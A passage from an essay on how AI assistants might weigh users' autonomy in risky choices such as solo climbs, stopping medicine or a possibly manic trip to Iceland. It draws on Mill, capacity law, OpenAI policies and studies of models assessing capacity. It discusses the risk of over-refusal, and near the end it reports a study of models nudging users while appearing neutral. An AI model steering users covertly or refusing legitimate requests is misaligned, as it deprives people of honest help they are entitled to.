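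The procedure depends on what the user has said. Mill warned that when society overrules someone about his own affairs, it relies on general presumptions that are "as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases". An assistant that assumes every climber has a family at home would make this mistake often. It can ask whether anyone else is affected, but only when the answer would change what it does.

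### The solo winter climb

*Self-regarding and other-regarding*, a University of Waterloo lesson on the harm principle, describes a case similar to the climber's. A thrill-seeker performs dangerous stunts alone in isolated places, without sensible precautions, and one stunt goes wrong. The lesson uses the case to show that it is not easy to tell which acts are self-regarding.

Some invented numbers help show the difficulty. Suppose the climber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a single climb. On an ordinary winter day, he has a 1 in 100 chance of needing rescue, and a rescue has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a rescuer, so the climb has a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing a rescuer. In a severe storm, he has a 1 in 5 chance of needing rescue, and a rescue has a 1 in 500 chance of killing a rescuer. The climb then has a 1 in 2,500 chance of killing a rescuer, which is 200 times higher.

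| Who else faces a loss | Chance of that loss from one climb (invented) | Have they consented? | Is the climb self-regarding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Not applicable | Yes |
| Volunteer rescuers, ordinary day | 1 in 500,000 that one dies | Yes, to ordinary risks | Yes |
| Volunteer rescuers, severe storm | 1 in 2,500 that one dies | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Roped partner who knows the risks | 1 in 1,000 that the partner dies | Yes | Yes |
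| Roped partner who has not seen the avalanche warning | 1 in 200 that the partner dies | No | No |
| Two dependent children at home | 1 in 1,000 that they lose their father | No, they are too young | No |

When the climber is alone and nobody would try to rescue him, only his own life is at risk. Mill thought that when there is a danger of harm but no certainty of it, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for going is good enough, so others should warn him but not stop him.

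On an ordinary day, the climb can still be classed as affecting only the climber, even though rescuers might be called out. They volunteered knowing that climbers get into trouble, and the extra risk from one more climb is tiny. The climber does owe them some care, such as leaving word of his route so that they don't have to search the whole mountain. In a storm, the risk is substantial, and it is less clear that the volunteers agreed to it. They may be free to stay at home, but people who join a rescue team are likely to feel bound to go, and a climber who sets out in a storm counting on them is making use of that feeling.

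Consent can matter more than the size of a risk, as the case of the roped partner shows. A partner who knows the route and the weather faces 500 times the risk that the rescuers face on an ordinary day, but the climb is still self-regarding because the two climbers chose it together. If the climber has seen a warning that raises the partner's risk to 1 in 200 and doesn't share it, the partner is a third party despite having agreed to the climb. As Saunders notes, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a person may consent to something without consenting to everything it brings with it. The climber can quickly fix this by sharing the warning and letting the partner decide.

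He has no such remedy with his children. The climb is no longer purely his own affair, because they can't consent to the risk, their loss would be severe and permanent, and he has a specific duty to look after them. This is true even though they are nowhere near the mountain and are no more likely to lose their father than he is to die. They would still lose him even if life insurance and a capable second parent protected their income and some of their care.

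This doesn't mean he should stay at home. Parents ordinarily take some risks for their own sake, and Mill left room for what he called "allowable self-preference". A single climb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death may fall within it. But if he makes 20 such climbs a winter for ten years, his chance of dying on one of them is about 18 per cent. An assistant that classifies each climb separately could approve all 200 without considering that figure, so when the chooser has a continuing duty to someone, it should consider the total risk of the habit as well as the risk of each trip.

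### Category, presumption or weight

An assistant could treat the result of the procedure as a category, a presumption or a weight.

If "self-regarding" is treated as a category, an act either belongs to it or doesn't, and if it does, other people's interests are not considered. This view is closest to that of Mill, who wrote that when conduct affects nobody else's interests, there is "no room for entertaining" the question of whether interference would do good. This strictness seems to conflict with his belief that happiness is the ultimate standard, since interfering must sometimes make people happier. Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, agrees that standard utilitarian reasoning cannot support an absolute rule, but argues that Mill's version can, because it values self-regarding acts themselves as well as their consequences.

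A category has practical merits for a system that answers millions of people. Users can predict how it will apply, testers can check it, and two climbers in the same position get the same treatment. It also prevents a model from reasoning its way to an exception. Its weakness is that the treatment of a request depends entirely on where the boundary lies. Slightly worse weather or one extra sentence about a partner could move a request from complete deference to full scrutiny, and a badly placed boundary would cause the same mistake in every conversation it affected.

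With a graded weight, each effect on another person counts in proportion to its size. Stephen would have preferred this, because he rejected any simple principle of liberty and wanted to compare the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in particular cases, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). A graded weight suits the rescuers' case because their risk rises gradually as the weather worsens, and the weight given to it rises too.

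If a model counts every small effect on other people, such as a sister's worry, a tiny cost to taxpayers or a neighbour's disapproval, these could add up to a reason to discourage almost anything. Ten quotes a similar worry from John Rawls about majorities. If enough people hate a private practice so intensely that the mere thought of it enrages them, a calculation that includes their feelings may favour suppressing it. A model would also have to estimate the weight of each effect from a few lines of text, and the user would find it hard to tell which one had decided the outcome.

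Stephen was a leading critic of fixed categories, but he wanted something very like one for private life. He insisted that law and public opinion should respect privacy "in all cases whatever", and compared regulating love or friendship to pulling an eyelash out of someone's eye with a pair of tongs.

Under a presumption, the assistant treats an adult's risky choice as self-regarding until the conversation contains evidence that the choice threatens the interests of a particular person who has not consented. This seems the best of the three approaches for most requests. It gives a definite answer when the assistant knows little, as is usual, and still lets the assistant change that answer if it learns of an uninformed partner or a storm. It works better when combined with parts of the other two. Other people's displeasure alone should never count as evidence against the presumption, however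 many share it, and once the presumption has failed, the assistant has to weigh how serious the risk is.

The main objection is that users may leave things out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people ask about winter climbs and 300,000 of them have dependent children whom they do not mention. A presumption treats these people as if they had no children, while the opposite presumption would lead the AI to bring up children with the 700,000 who have none. The first error is less serious than it looks, because parents know that they have children and have probably thought about them before choosing a route. It is more serious when the user has overlooked someone or is hiding something from them, as with the partner who has not seen the avalanche warning. One short question about who else is going would reveal that partner.

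Large numbers of users also make rare harms predictable. If one rescuer dies for every 500,000 ordinary climbs, two million climbs would lead to about four rescuer deaths, along with some 2,000 climber deaths. An assistant is responsible for at most the climbs that would not have happened, or would have gone better, without its help, and good information about a route may save lives. Still, a developer can see the total risk across many climbs, which a single climber can't, so it could reasonably have its model suggest leaving a route plan whenever someone is heading somewhere remote, without treating any one climber as a danger to others.

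## Checking whether the choice is the person's own

Others do not always have to respect a choice that endangers nobody else. In Conly's example, someone who mistakes antifreeze for a sports drink is the only person at risk, but has not chosen to drink poison. An assistant that finds no risk to third parties still has to consider whether the choice is voluntary.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone who sees this may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river." If he already knows about the danger and wants to risk it, bystanders may only warn him.

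Force is permitted only when there is no time to talk, and an assistant almost always has time. It can tell the woman who wants to stop her medicine what may happen if she stops suddenly, and answer her question in the same message. A user's ignorance is therefore a good reason for an assistant to explain, but rarely a good reason to withhold help. The exception is a user who, like the antifreeze drinker, will not take in the warning.

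Mill makes a further exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection. Bystanders may hold such a person back even after warning them, since the warning may not have worked. Mill's example does not settle what to do about a sane adult who walks onto the bridge knowing it will certainly collapse, which is the problem suicide raises.

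### Degrees of voluntariness

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a general account. He describes a perfectly voluntary choice as one that a competent adult makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts, without being threatened or manipulated, and with judgment unimpaired by drugs, exhaustion or strong passion. Hardly anyone chooses a career or a spouse under those conditions, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and asks whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake.

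A choice can fail to be fully the person's own because of ignorance, pressure, intoxication, disturbed mood or immaturity, and these need different remedies. If the woman thinks her medicine is a vitamin, the assistant can correct her in a sentence. If her husband has threatened to leave unless she stops taking it, more facts about the medicine will not help. A threat differs from advice or pleading because it makes one of her options worse. Immaturity takes years to pass, but intoxication and disturbed mood usually pass sooner, so a man who drafts his resignation while drunk may only need to wait until he is sober.

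Feinberg's 1971 essay *Legal Paternalism* has an example that fits an assistant well, because it involves a helper who objects to a request. A patient asks a doctor for a drug, and the doctor objects that it will harm him. If the patient replies that the drug is harmless, they disagree about a fact, and the patient may be wrong. If he says he wants the drug because it will harm him, Feinberg would presume that the choice is not voluntary until there is good evidence that it is. If he says the pleasure will be worth the damage, he is making a judgement about how to live, and a soft paternalist would not object as long as he is in a fit state to make it.

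Any of these people might say "I don't care about the risks," so an assistant often cannot tell which of them it is talking to until it knows why the user wants something.

### The four abilities

Doctors face the same problem whenever a patient refuses treatment. Most learn a method developed by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who in 1988 set out four abilities that make up decision-making capacity. They later built an interview around these abilities, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a German study that used the interview, defines the abilities as understanding information about the treatment, relating it to one's own situation (appreciation), weighing the alternatives logically, and expressing a decision consistently.

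The woman understands if she can explain in her own words what the medicine does and what may happen if she stops taking it. She appreciates this if she accepts that it applies to her. People can understand without appreciating, for example if they agree that the illness returns in most patients but insist that it cannot return in them because they were never ill. She reasons if she can compare the side effects with the chance of a relapse in light of what she cares about. She expresses a choice if she can state one and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

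She can have all of these abilities and still disagree with her doctor. But they don't cover everything Feinberg had in mind, because a person can be able to understand the facts without knowing them. The man at the bridge has full capacity but doesn't know he is about to fall into a river. A woman whose husband is threatening her may also have full capacity and still not be choosing freely.

According to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, the interview depends heavily on verbal ability, especially recall, which may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. A chat depends on verbal ability even more, so someone who writes in a second language or types badly may look confused without being so. But the explanation stays on the screen, so the user does not have to remember it. The review *Assessment of decisional capacity* points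 out that the interview also presupposes a patient with an illness and a treatment to decide on. Its questions adapt easily, but using them on the climber's plan extends the interview well beyond its original purpose.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions about people aged 16 or over who may lack capacity. Its test resembles the clinical one. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Three of the Act's rules would be useful to an assistant.

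Everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise, so the woman does not have to prove hers. Before concluding that she lacks it, others must take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as explaining the matter more simply. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. Without this last rule, a doctor could treat every refusal of good advice as evidence of incapacity, and patients would have the right to choose only when they agreed with their doctors.

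Under the official code of practice, an unwise decision can prompt a closer look if it is obviously irrational or out of character, or if the person repeatedly takes serious risks. The "out of character" condition is important for an assistant. A solo winter climb is in character for a man who has climbed for twenty winters, but it might not be for someone who has never been up a mountain and decided to go last night.

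Capacity also concerns one decision at one time. A person with dementia may be able to choose what to eat but not whether to sell a house, and on a good morning may be able to decide about the house too. The High Court applied this principle in 1993, before the Act, to a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who was detained in Broadmoor, a secure hospital. He had refused to let surgeons amputate a gangrenous leg. The surgeon put the man's chance of surviving without the operation at about 15 per cent. The man also believed, falsely, that he had had a great career in medicine. The judge still found that he had taken in the information about his leg, believed it and weighed it, so his refusal stood.

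An assistant that learns of a diagnosis should consider whether it affects the particular choice being made. If a woman once mentioned that she has schizophrenia, that gives the assistant no reason to doubt her choice of holiday, and not much reason to doubt her choice about a medicine for her skin. The diagnosis is more relevant if the medicine she wants to stop treats the schizophrenia, because the illness may affect how she sees her need for it. Even then, the assistant should find out how she is thinking, because she may well be thinking clearly.

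Even doctors find such tests hard to apply. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for assessing these patients, so physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

### Whether riskier choices need more capacity

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the required level of capacity should rise with the risk of the choice. On their view, an assessor who sets the standard must balance protecting people from harm through choices they could not really make against leaving them the decisions that are theirs. The harm from setting the standard too low grows with the danger of the choice, so the standard should rise too. The judge Lord Donaldson stated the same principle in a 1992 English case: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Feinberg similarly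 asks for a choice to be more voluntary when the harm could not be undone.

On this sliding scale, a patient may be competent to consent to an operation but not to refuse it, if refusing is much more dangerous, even though the patient must understand the same facts in both cases. Buchanan and Brock accept this odd consequence.

Mark Wicclair, a philosopher who replied to them in 1991, thought this was a good reason to reject the scale. Capacity is supposed to be the ability to perform a mental task, and a task does not become harder because more depends on it. Some grave decisions are simple, such as the one facing the man in Broadmoor. He had to grasp that he would probably die if he kept his leg, which is easier to understand than many choices between two safe pension plans. Wicclair would require more ability when a decision is more complex, but not merely because it is more dangerous.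 He also worried that the scale would let doctors practise hard paternalism, overruling patients for their own good while reporting that the patients lacked capacity.

Wicclair seems right about ability. But part of the case for the scale still holds if the scale sets how much evidence of ability is needed. An assessor could require the same ability for every decision of a given difficulty and still want to be surer that the person has it when a mistake would be fatal. Similarly, a climber checks his knots more carefully above a cliff than on a practice wall, though the standard for a good knot is the same in both places.

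Under a sliding scale of ability, an assistant would hold the woman to a higher standard than someone choosing a paint colour, and might conclude that she falls short. Under Wicclair's fixed standard, it would judge her only by whether she can handle the facts her decision involves. Under a sliding scale of evidence, it would ask her a question or two that it would not ask about the paint, and accept an ordinary competent answer. This last approach suits an assistant best because an assistant usually starts with little information. However, a few messages cannot make anyone certain, so an assistant that keeps asking until it feels certain will never finish.

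Either sliding scale can also be applied unfairly. An assistant that treats stopping a medicine as the risky option will question women who want to stop but not women who want to continue, some of whom may understand their medicine no better. Continuing has risks too, such as side effects. A developer could check for this by testing the model on both choices in cases with similar dangers and seeing whether it demands more from the user who disagrees with the doctor.

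### What a clinician can observe and a chat model cannot

When judging a person's capacity to make a choice, a model working from text has much less evidence in most respects, though not all, than a doctor who can look at the patient.

| What bears on the judgement | Clinician in the room | Chat model working from text |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and expression | Can see agitation, tremor or a blank face | Knows only what the user describes |
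| Speech | Can hear slurring, racing speech or long pauses | Has the wording, and typing errors with many possible causes |
| Alcohol and drugs | Can smell alcohol and order a test | Depends on what the user says |
| Pressure from others | Can ask the husband to leave the room | Cannot tell who is reading, or even who is typing |
| Physical causes of confusion | Can examine the patient for infection or injury | Can only suggest that somebody does so |
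| Usual behaviour | Can read records and telephone relatives, but may never have met the patient | May have months of conversations and saved memories |

The method can still work when the interviewer can't see the patient. The German researchers interviewed people with advanced cancer by telephone. But they were trained, used a structured set of questions, and spoke to people who had agreed to answer them. Users would find an assistant unbearable if it questioned all of them this way.

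A long history with a user may help an assistant judge whether a choice is the person's own. An assistant that has helped the Iceland-bound user from OpenAI's example with spreadsheets for a year might know whether that person always talks about universal truths, which a doctor meeting them for the first time cannot know. OpenAI gave this kind of evidence more attention in the October 2026 Model Spec. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises several pages of instructions as telling the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request.

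If a user mentioned a bad depression two years ago, the assistant could easily treat every bold plan as a sign of relapse, contrary to the principle that capacity concerns one decision at one time. The assistant's record of a user's history can also have gaps. OpenAI warned in its 2025 edition that ChatGPT may cut very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts without the user realising. Someone who explained at the start that they have bipolar disorder may wrongly assume the assistant still has that information.

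### Studies of language models judging capacity

The most direct test so far is a study from Turkey, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026). It used 234 cases in which a civil court had asked a hospital board whether an adult should be placed under guardianship. Specialists rewrote each file as an anonymous summary without the board's conclusion. Three models then recommended full guardianship, one of three other measures, or no measure, based on the summary and the relevant law.

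Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the board most often, in 86.3 per cent of cases. Much of that agreement is easy to achieve, because a program that recommended full guardianship for everybody would have agreed in 65.8 per cent of cases. But such a program would have identified none of the people for whom the board recommended no guardianship, while each model identified at least 91 per cent of them.

The models did badly on the cases in between. Turkish law has a separate form of guardianship for people who cannot manage because of old age, disability or serious illness and who ask for help themselves. The board chose it for 27 people. The models identified only about 30 per cent of these cases and usually recommended full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. The errors are also partly due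 to the summaries, which left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, as this form requires. The study cannot separate the two causes. If the models do treat partial impairment as total incapacity, they are making a severe form of mistaken intervention. Repeating the question would not have helped much, since a month later the models gave the same answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

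Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The board recommended full guardianship for 91 per cent of the people with dementia, so a model trained to match its recommendations could score well by treating the diagnosis as almost decisive.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models and clinicians assess symptoms that can undermine capacity. A trained performer played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews of about half an hour each. Ten models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched the videos. Both groups rated 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct ratings.

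| Interview | GPT-5.1, from the transcript | Average clinician, from the video |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures also overstate the model's performance, because the researchers chose GPT-5.1 and its settings after seeing which did best on the same three interviews. Still, the text alone evidently contained a great deal of information about mania, which matters for the Iceland case.

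GPT-5.1 and the clinicians differed more in the kinds of errors they made than in their scores. Nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness, can only be assessed by watching the patient. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated these impossible to assess 63 per cent of the time, while individual clinicians did so 4 per cent of the time. When clinicians were wrong about an absent symptom, they usually judged it present, whereas GPT-5.1 more often declined to judge. Declining to judge is the better error for an assistant if it then asks a question, but the worse one if it refuses the request.

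Both studies used models from late 2025, and both made the task easier than ordinary conversation does. Doctors had already examined the Turkish patients, and a psychiatrist had drawn out the answers in the German interviews. The researchers also told the models what to look for. In a chat about flights, the model has to detect, without being told, that there is something to assess.

### The sleepless user who wants to fly to Iceland

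In OpenAI's 2025 example of mania, a user who has not slept for two nights feels incredible and closer to universal truths. The user wants the cheapest direct flight to Iceland tomorrow to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". Without listing any flights, the approved reply acknowledges the user's energy, says that this may be an impulsive decision, and suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation celebrates the user's energy and then lists flights.

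OpenAI is probably right to want caution here, but the message contains several details that would mean little on their own.

| Detail | Ordinary explanations | When it would justify doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Two nights without sleep | A new baby, a deadline, insomnia | The user does not feel tired |
| Feeling incredible | Good news, a new relationship | The mood has no clear cause and is unlike the user |
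| Closeness to universal truths | Religion, meditation, philosophy | The belief is new and seems to demand action |
| Flying tomorrow | Free time and spare money | The user cannot say why it must be tomorrow |
| Going to see the Northern Lights | Tourism | Never, by itself |

The lack of sleep is the best evidence because the person still feels energetic. Most people feel terrible after two nights awake. Needing little sleep while feeling full of energy is a standard symptom of mania, unlike lying awake exhausted. Psychiatrists normally require about a week of raised mood and energy before they diagnose a manic episode, or four days for the milder form, hypomania. Two nights are too few for a diagnosis, but they could be the start of an episode.

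The example is persuasive because its details fit together. Both the user's reason for travelling and the hurry come from the elation. Evidence that a choice is doubtful, rather than only unusual, should concern how the person is reaching the decision or a change from how they normally are, not how few people would make the same decision. A woman who has saved for three years to spend the winter alone in Iceland photographing the sky is more unusual than a tourist, but nothing suggests that her judgement is impaired. Mill devoted a chapter of *On Liberty* to defending people like her.

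Even a good set of signs will lead a model to wrongly suspect many people of mania if few of the users it assesses are manic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 users mention lost sleep and a sudden trip, and that 2,000 of them are manic. If the model detects 80 per cent of the manic users and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the rest, it will suspect 1,600 people correctly and 9,800 incorrectly, so about one suspicion in seven will be right. That justifies asking the user a question, but not treating them as ill.

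The assistant could also ask a question that tests the ability in doubt. This user probably understands what a plane ticket costs and can certainly express a choice, but mania is likely to disturb the ability to weigh options. The assistant might ask what would be lost by going next week. Somebody who answers that next week would be fine, and cheaper, is weighing the options well, while somebody who answers that the lights will stop speaking to them on Thursday is not. It would also be useful to ask whether this has happened before, since people who have had manic episodes often recognise the beginning of another.

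The approved reply includes neither question. Because the bad reply both encourages the mood and supplies the flights, it is unclear whether listing them in a neutral tone, next to an expression of concern, would also have been wrong. On any sliding scale, an assistant needs little evidence to list fares, because the user could find them in a minute and the list commits nobody to anything. An assistant with the user's credit card and permission to book should want better evidence before it pays.

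The assistant's memory of the user could change its judgement in either direction. If the user books sudden trips every few months and comes home happy, tomorrow's flight is in character. But if the user, while well, told the assistant in the spring that an earlier episode began with sleepless nights and a plane ticket, and asked it to point this out next time, raising the matter follows the user's own instruction.

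OpenAI made the assistant's response to delusions depend on the user's distress. A user who calmly remarks that newscasters can read their thoughts should get a gentle question about other explanations. If the same belief is causing stress and the user wants help finding out why the newscasters chose them, OpenAI counts the gentle question as a minor failure and wants the assistant to suggest talking to a clinician. This seems sensible, but distress is a poor guide to mania because people with mania often feel wonderful.

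### Minors making their own choices

Mill left children out of his principle, but they become able to make different decisions at different ages. English law recognised this in the Gillick case. Victoria Gillick challenged government guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents, and the House of Lords ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make up their own mind on the matter in question.

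Gillick competence, like adult capacity, is specific to the decision. A 14-year-old may be competent to accept a vaccination but not to agree to major surgery. Unlike an adult, who is presumed competent, someone under 16 has to be shown to be competent. Even then, English courts have overridden teenagers who refused life-saving treatment, though the same teenagers would have been allowed to accept it. Wicclair found the same odd result in the sliding scale.

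If a 15-year-old asks the woman's question about stopping a medicine, an assistant following Gillick would look at what the teenager understands. It might explain the effects fully to one who wants to discuss them with a doctor, and be more careful with one who plans to stop secretly. (Parents who decide for a child raise a different problem, because the person choosing is not the one who takes the medicine.)

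OpenAI relies much more on age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage real-world support, to treat teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension, and to be transparent. The model takes extra care over subjects such as dangerous activities, drugs, dieting, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It would therefore be more cautious with a 17-year-old who has climbed for ten winters than with a 19-year-old beginner. The rule is cruder than Gillick but easier to apply consistently, and a confident 13-year-old does not get more freedom by sounding grown up.

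To apply an age rule, a system needs to know the user's age, which users can lie about. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the company began estimating whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that general topics of conversation may count as well. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult's account may be moved to the version for teenagers. When the system is unsure, OpenAI applies the teenage protections.

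This system errs in both directions, as any test of capacity can. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times took roughly 12 per cent of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have treated about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in teen mode and worried about what they would have to reveal to get out.

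An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days and does not pass it to OpenAI. This is a modest burden for most people, though not for someone who lacks documents or has good reason to stay anonymous. A teenager whom the system takes for an adult has no similar reason to correct the mistake, so the remaining safeguard is what comes up in the conversation. If the user mentions a maths test on Friday and a mother who mustn't find out, the assistant should stop assuming that the user is an adult just because the account is marked as an adult's.

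## Choosing a response

An assistant that correctly concludes that a winter climb is the climber's own business still has several possible replies. It could give him the route alone, include this morning's avalanche forecast, or give him the route after telling him that the plan looks reckless. All of these leave the decision with him. The classification rules out a refusal meant to keep him at home, but it doesn't determine which of the other replies is best.

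Knowing that an act affects a third party doesn't determine how an assistant should respond. A parent who wants to take a child off a treatment may not know what the treatment is for, and the child will be safer if the parent finds out. If the assistant refuses to discuss the treatment because a child is involved, it may leave the child worse off.

### From a plain answer to an alert

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise products that can only comply or refuse. They propose gradual steps, from nudging the user to challenging them to suggesting outside support. A fuller list has eight responses, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

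| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | The choice is the user's and they seem to know what matters | An experienced climber asks where a route starts |
| Add a relevant fact | The user may not know something that could change the decision | Some medicines cause symptoms when people stop them suddenly |
| Ask a question | The answer would change the reply | Does the child's doctor know about the plan? |
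| Voice disagreement once | The assistant has a reason that the user has not addressed | A partner would make the climb much safer |
| Withhold part | One detail adds a lot of danger and little understanding | Explaining what a long fast does without giving a schedule |
| Decline | Helping would gravely wrong someone, or the choice is very probably not voluntary, and no partial answer is safe | A parent wants to hide from doctors that a sick child has stopped treatment |
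| Offer help | The user may need support that a conversation can't give | A counselling service, or words for raising the subject with a friend |
| Alert someone else | Somebody is in grave danger and milder responses are unlikely to prevent it | A user names a person he intends to kill |

The best choice is usually the mildest response that deals with the problem. The assistant should normally disagree only once. The climber may learn something the first time the assistant tells him to take a partner, but by the fifth time he is learning nothing and may give in just to end the argument. If he later mentions that the forecast has worsened, the assistant has a new reason to object and can speak up again.

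OpenAI trains its models to give a partial or general answer where full detail could be unsafe, a method that its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) calls safe completions. The model should still tell the user that something is missing.

Offering help is hard to place on the list because a line about a counselling service takes only a second to read after a full answer, but is a refusal if it replaces the answer. The law may sometimes remove the assistant's choice about whether to offer help. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that crisis-intervention protocols are a common theme of twelve US state laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027.

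### Informing, assisting, encouraging and acting

An assistant can help with a choice in four ways, and the user's autonomy supports some more than others. When the woman asks about stopping her medicine, the assistant informs her if it explains what stopping does. It assists her if it drafts a plan for her to take to her doctor. It encourages her if it says she would be braver without the tablets. If it uses her pharmacy account to cancel the prescription, it carries out the act as her agent.

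Respect for her autonomy most strongly supports informing her, because she needs the facts whichever way she decides and remains free to continue or stop after reading them. Assistance helps her with only one of those options. Respect for her choice is still a good reason to assist, but a right to do something is mainly a right not to be prevented from doing it, and gives her a weaker claim to anyone's help. Many legal systems make a similar distinction by punishing people who assist a suicide even though suicide itself is not a crime.

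Her autonomy supports the assistant acting for her less than it supports the other responses. If she has to ring the pharmacy herself, she has another chance to change her mind. She can ignore a reply that misreads her, but if the assistant misreads her and uses her password to cancel the prescription, she loses it. So the assistant needs better evidence before it cancels the prescription, or pays for the flight to Iceland, than before it explains. It needs less evidence to book the climber's train than to take either of those actions, because he can cancel the ticket.

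Encouragement is hard to place between assisting and acting. If the woman has already decided and asks for moral support, encouragement helps her do what she chose, but if she is still deciding, it pushes her towards one option, and her autonomy is no reason to do that. Mill thought people must be free to advise one another to do whatever they are free to do, but he was unsure whether this held when the adviser profits from the advice. A company that earns more when users enjoy their conversations has some interest in encouraging them.

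Informing can also be hard to distinguish from assisting. One test is whether the information would matter to someone who decided against the act. An avalanche forecast would, because it might be their reason for staying home, but the best hour to cross a particular gully matters only to someone who goes. By this test, a route description is assistance, so a climber has a slightly weaker claim to it than to the forecast, though still a strong one if nobody else is at risk.

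### One reply for a thousand people

Many people send nearly the same message, and a model that can't tell them apart will give them nearly the same reply. It can therefore treat its reply as a policy and choose the one that would be best for the whole group of people who might plausibly send that message.

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to do a long water-only fast. Most are curious. Some have an illness or take a medicine that makes fasting especially dangerous, and may not realise it. Others have an eating disorder. The assistant considers three replies. The full plan explains the fast and gives a day-by-day schedule. The careful answer explains what a long fast does to the body, who is in most danger, why eating again afterwards is also risky, and why a doctor should supervise. It also mentions support for people who struggle with food, and says that it is leaving out a schedule. The refusal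 gives only the number of an eating-disorder helpline.

The scores below are invented. One point is the value of the full plan to a curious person.

| Reply | Each curious person | Each person at medical risk | Each person with an eating disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | +1 | −10 | −20 |
| Careful answer | +0.8 | +5 | −5 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | −2 | +2 |

The careful answer helps people at medical risk the most because it may tell them about a danger they had missed. It still does some harm to people with an eating disorder, who may dwell on the explanation and skip the warnings. Multiplying each group's score by the number of people in the group, then adding the results, gives a total for each reply.

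| Curious / at medical risk / eating disorder | Full plan | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 80 / 20 | −300 | **+1,020** | −570 |
| 990 / 8 / 2 | **+870** | +822 | −507 |
| 150 / 50 / 800 | −16,350 | −3,630 | **+1,425** |

The first mix might be the users of a general assistant, for whom the careful answer is best by a wide margin. The second might be physiology students using a teaching tool, for whom the full plan is slightly better. The third might be people who also ask how to stop their family noticing, for whom refusal is best. If the number at medical risk stays at 80, refusal becomes better than the careful answer once 212 of the 1,000 have an eating disorder.

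These results depend heavily on the scores. If most people with an eating disorder responded to a refusal by finding a schedule without warnings on a forum, another response could score higher than refusal even in the third case. A developer would need evidence about what people do after a refusal.

Adding up the scores is also objectionable in principle, because it lets the vulnerability of a few people decide what everyone else may read. A curious adult may reasonably resent a refusal, even though it isn't strictly paternalistic toward her, since it is meant to protect other people who typed the same words. The careful answer lowers her score by only 0.2 of a point, so she would have little reason to complain about it. The assistant should therefore look for a way to tell the senders apart before refusing everyone. It could ask whether the user takes any medicines, since people at medical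 risk have every reason to answer truthfully. A question about eating disorders would work less well, because people who are hiding one have a reason to lie.

### Advice that only looks neutral

A reply can tell users that the decision is theirs and still push them towards one option. In their November study *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this by putting 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

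The researchers first made each model pick a side. They then asked it, in fresh conversations, to argue for a given side, to discuss the question hypothetically with a user who leaned one way, or to advise a user who actually faced the decision. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had picked.

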